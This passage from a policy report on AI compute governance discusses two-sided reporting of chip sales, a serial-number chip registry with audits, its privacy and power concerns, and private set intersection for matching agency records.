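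Much of the improvement came from officials contacting the companies responsible. In its latest round, ESMA had national regulators contact 86 reporting firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported trades had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. In early 2024, clearing house members reported contracts worth about a third more in total than the clearing houses' own figure. The gap fell to about 5% after just two firms improved their reports. Chip sales are also concentrated in a few large companies, so a similar effort would probably work well.

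#### Should both sides report chip sales?

ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists having both sides report each trade as one of the three biggest costs in financial reporting, mainly because firms have to investigate every mismatch. ESMA still rejected a full move to reports from one side because regulators would lose the independent second report they use to find errors. It recommends that a bank or other financial firm report for both sides when it trades with an ordinary company. Ordinary companies are about 55% of those that have to report but account for less than 10% of trades.

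That compromise makes less sense for chips. The small firms that would stop reporting derivatives matter little to the total, but small and unfamiliar chip buyers are the ones that worry export officials most, so a report from the buyer is worth requiring. If Larkfell reported 250 servers and QML Compute reported receiving 230, an official would have 20 servers to ask about. Two companies working together could still file matching false reports, and only an inspection would expose them.

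The second report would also usually come from another country. TRAction notes that repositories don't pair EU reports with British ones, although the two systems share an origin. The United States and Malaysia would need an agreement to compare chip reports, and American confidentiality rules for export filings would complicate that agreement.

### A registry of individual chips

A company code identifies the buyer, but an official who sees two sales of 250 servers still can't tell whether they are the same servers. A chip registry would solve this by recording each chip's serial number and current holder.

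*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes an international registry for the advanced chips used in AI supercomputers. Manufacturers would put a unique identifier on each chip, and producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Convergence Analysis, a research group, examined an American version shortly before the 2024 election. It recommended that BIS run the registry and start with the chip designers, since Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market. Avellar and Grunewald want a BIS registry mainly so that officials can pick chips at random and ask for them back. They also think BIS could use it as a single list for checking other reports.

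The proposals differ in how much they would record. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would include each chip's location and declared use as well as its owners, and Ansari describes tracking that continues until a chip is destroyed. For one of QML Compute's chips, the entries might look like this:

| Event | Who reports it | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Nvidia, using the factory's records | Serial number, model and total processing performance |
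| Assembly | Larkfell | Serial number of the server that contains the chip |
| First sale | Larkfell; Pemberlin confirms | Pemberlin's LEI as the new holder |
| Resale | Pemberlin; QML Compute confirms | QML Compute's LEI, the site in Johor and the declared use |
| Move to another site | QML Compute | New location |
| Repair | QML Compute and the repairer | Whether the chip returned or a new one replaced it |
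| Scrapping | QML Compute and the recycler | Date and proof of destruction |

Registration has to begin at manufacture because some companies, such as Google, design chips for their own data centres. A registry that began with the first sale would miss any chip that its designer never sold.

The registry could then use the same arithmetic as inspectors of nuclear material:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips sold − chips scrapped

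If QML Compute began the year with 2,000 chips, sold 500 and scrapped nine, it should have 1,491. If inspectors counted 1,450, QML Compute would have to explain what happened to 41 chips.

#### Audits and responsibility

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. A reseller would then want its buyer to confirm each sale, because otherwise the reseller would remain liable. The rule works well against established companies, but a reseller that exists only to divert chips can close down.

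The same paper recommends random audits along the supply chain, from chip factories to data centres. Auditors wouldn't have to check every chip, since anyone assembling enough for a frontier training run would need to divert a great many. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes much broader audits, covering computing logs, building entry records, and cybersecurity. Those audits could show how the chips were used, but they would cost far more than a stock count and reveal much more about the business.

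Auditors must also check that each serial number is on the right chip. A smuggler could put copied labels on replicas or, as Avellar and Grunewald warn, move a label from one genuine chip to another. A registry that listed only printed numbers would detect neither problem, so it should also record something that lets inspectors confirm each chip's cryptographic identity.

Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as feasible within a year. They also suggest registering data centres, perhaps those that use more than one megawatt, including some that have no AI chips yet but could install them later. Data centres are much harder to move than chips, so a list of them would go out of date more slowly.

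### Chips that the registry would miss

The most obvious objection to a chip registry is that companies have already bought millions of AI chips. A registry could ask owners to declare them, but smugglers would have no reason to comply. Supporters can reply that these chips will soon provide only a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. If that capacity doubled every year, chips made before the registry began would provide at most half of it after one year and an eighth after three.

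The old chips would remain just as powerful, though. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that new training methods can combine different kinds of chips, so a developer could add old unregistered chips to new registered ones and pass a legal threshold unnoticed. If only 14,000 of Northlight's 20,000 H100s had been registered, the registered chips would have accounted for about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations over the five-month rental, and the other 6,000 would have taken the total above 10²⁶. Even so, according to the paper, a registry that covers most computing capacity should be hard to evade, because training across scattered sites is less efficient and so takes more chips.

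Secret production is a smaller worry. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make the relevant chips in 2023, and building another in secret would be extremely difficult. A more realistic gap is known production that the registry doesn't cover. China makes its own AI chips, and their makers won't report to BIS. This matters little for enforcing American export controls, which aim to keep American technology out of certain hands. It would be a serious gap in an international agreement to limit AI training, so China would have to take part.

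#### Resale abroad

Most of the difficulty would come after the first export. Convergence Analysis wrote that the United States had no precedent for making two foreign organisations report transfers between them. It thought the government could require these reports by expanding the rule that applies American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology, and by cutting off companies that refused. It also expected allies to object to the surveillance.

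BIS's monthly sales reports are now a limited precedent for a registry, because foreign resellers have to file them too. BIS could start a registry by adding serial numbers to those reports, which would also prevent double counting. But the registry would cover only new shipments to certain buyers in five countries.

### Who would control the information?

A full registry would show how many chips each AI company owned and where it kept them. Competitors could use that to guess the size of a company's next model, and a thief or a hostile government would have a list of the most valuable sites. The danger is greater if the registry's operator has weak security, and Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's technology as outdated. Supporters of a registry should probably want BIS to replace its computer systems before it collects this data.

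The operator could reduce the harm from a leak by storing only the country and leaving precise locations with the owners until an inspector needed them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also suggests tracking only certain chips, or only large quantities, to protect individuals' privacy. A student with a gaming computer would then have nothing to register. But a smuggler could get around an exemption for small purchases by making many of them, so the rule would have to add up purchases by the same group.

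The objection about government power is harder to answer. Convergence Analysis argues that registration alone wouldn't restrict anyone and so wouldn't slow innovation, but accepts that it would make later limits on computing easier to impose. For some supporters that is the purpose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is subtitled "Building the Pause Button". Someone who opposes such limits therefore has a good reason to oppose even a harmless first version of the registry. A law could restrict what officials may do with the data, but a later legislature could change that law once the registry exists.

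### Matching records without a central database

Agencies could instead keep their own records and answer narrow questions from each other. This requires a legal gateway, a provision that lets one agency give another specified information for a specified purpose. For example, Congress could allow BIS to tell New York's AI office whether a named company's corporate group had bought more than a certain amount of computing capacity in the past year. New York would get a yes or no without seeing the export filings.

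More than 100 authorities use European derivatives data, but the EU's energy regulator sees only energy and emissions contracts, and a central bank sees mainly contracts that involve its own currency or its government's debt. The repositories that hold the data have to filter it for each authority. Agostoni and colleagues cite a 2021 ESMA project which found that authorities had sometimes received too much or too little data, so the filters need auditing.

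#### Private set intersection

Sometimes even asking about a company would reveal confidential information. Malaysia may not want to tell BIS which companies it is investigating, and BIS may not want to hand over its list of buyers. Private set intersection lets two organisations find the names on both of their lists without showing each other the rest.

Suppose Malaysia is investigating QML Compute and Velmory Compute, while BIS has sales records for QML Compute and Tessaline Cloud. Both use the same public formula to turn each company's LEI into a number. Malaysia's secret key is 3 and BIS's is 5.

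1. Malaysia raises each of its numbers to the power of 3, divides by 47 and keeps the remainder. BIS does the same with the power of 5.
2. They exchange the results in a random order.
3. Each applies its own key to the numbers it received, and BIS returns Malaysia's in the order they came.
4. Malaysia looks for numbers that appear in both sets.

| Company | Starting number | After the first key | After both keys |
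|---|---|---|---|
| QML Compute, on Malaysia's list | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Velmory Compute, on Malaysia's list | 11 | 15 | 43 |
| QML Compute, on BIS's list | 5 | 23 | 41 |
| Tessaline Cloud, on BIS's list | 13 | 40 | 33 |

QML Compute ends up as 41 on both lists, because raising a number to the power of 3 and then 5 gives the same result as 5 and then 3. Malaysia learns that BIS has a record of QML Compute, but doesn't learn that it also has one of Tessaline. Anyone could break this example by trying every key, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical.

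The secret keys are essential because, if the agencies scrambled the names with only a public formula, either could run the whole company register through it and see which results matched the other's list. Even with keys, Malaysia could put every company in its register on its own list and discover all of BIS's Malaysian buyers, so the agencies would need to limit the length of the lists and record the searches. They would still need a legal gateway, because a match is itself confidential information.

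#### Misspelt names

This method works only if both agencies have exactly the same text. "QML Compute" and "Q.M.L. Computing" would become unrelated numbers, and nobody could tell from them that the names were similar. If 10% of the names on each list contained independent errors, the agencies would find only about 81% of the true matches. In IBM's accounting records, searching for identical company names found only 28% of the matches.

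The agencies could encode each name's two-letter pieces separately, so that similar names, such as "qml compute" and "qml computing", would produce similar codes. But these codes also reveal more, because an attacker who knows which pieces are common in company names can sometimes work out the original names from how often each pattern appears.

A shared company code such as the LEI would remove most of this problem, because an agency can check the code for typing errors before encrypting it. Serial numbers would also work well. Malaysia and Thailand could compare encrypted lists of the chips in their data centres, and a serial number on both lists would suggest a copied label or an unreported move. Cloud providers could use similar techniques to add up a customer's chips without showing each other their own figures. This could catch Northlight if it divided its 20,000 chips among three providers.

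#### Is central collection worth the risk?

Europe's experience with derivatives data is a strong argument for keeping at least some records together. Officials improved the data by finding reports that almost matched, working out why they differed, and contacting the companies. They couldn't have done this with encrypted lists, where a near match looks the same as no match. A central registry would also make random audits far easier, because auditors need a list to sample from.

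But a registry could provide those benefits while holding only each new chip's serial number, model, country and current holder. Cloud providers would keep the records of who used the chips and for what. This seems better than the fuller proposals because the most sensitive information would stay spread among many companies. An official could see that 2,000 chips had passed from Pemberlin to QML Compute, but would still need a legal reason to ask who was running programs on them.
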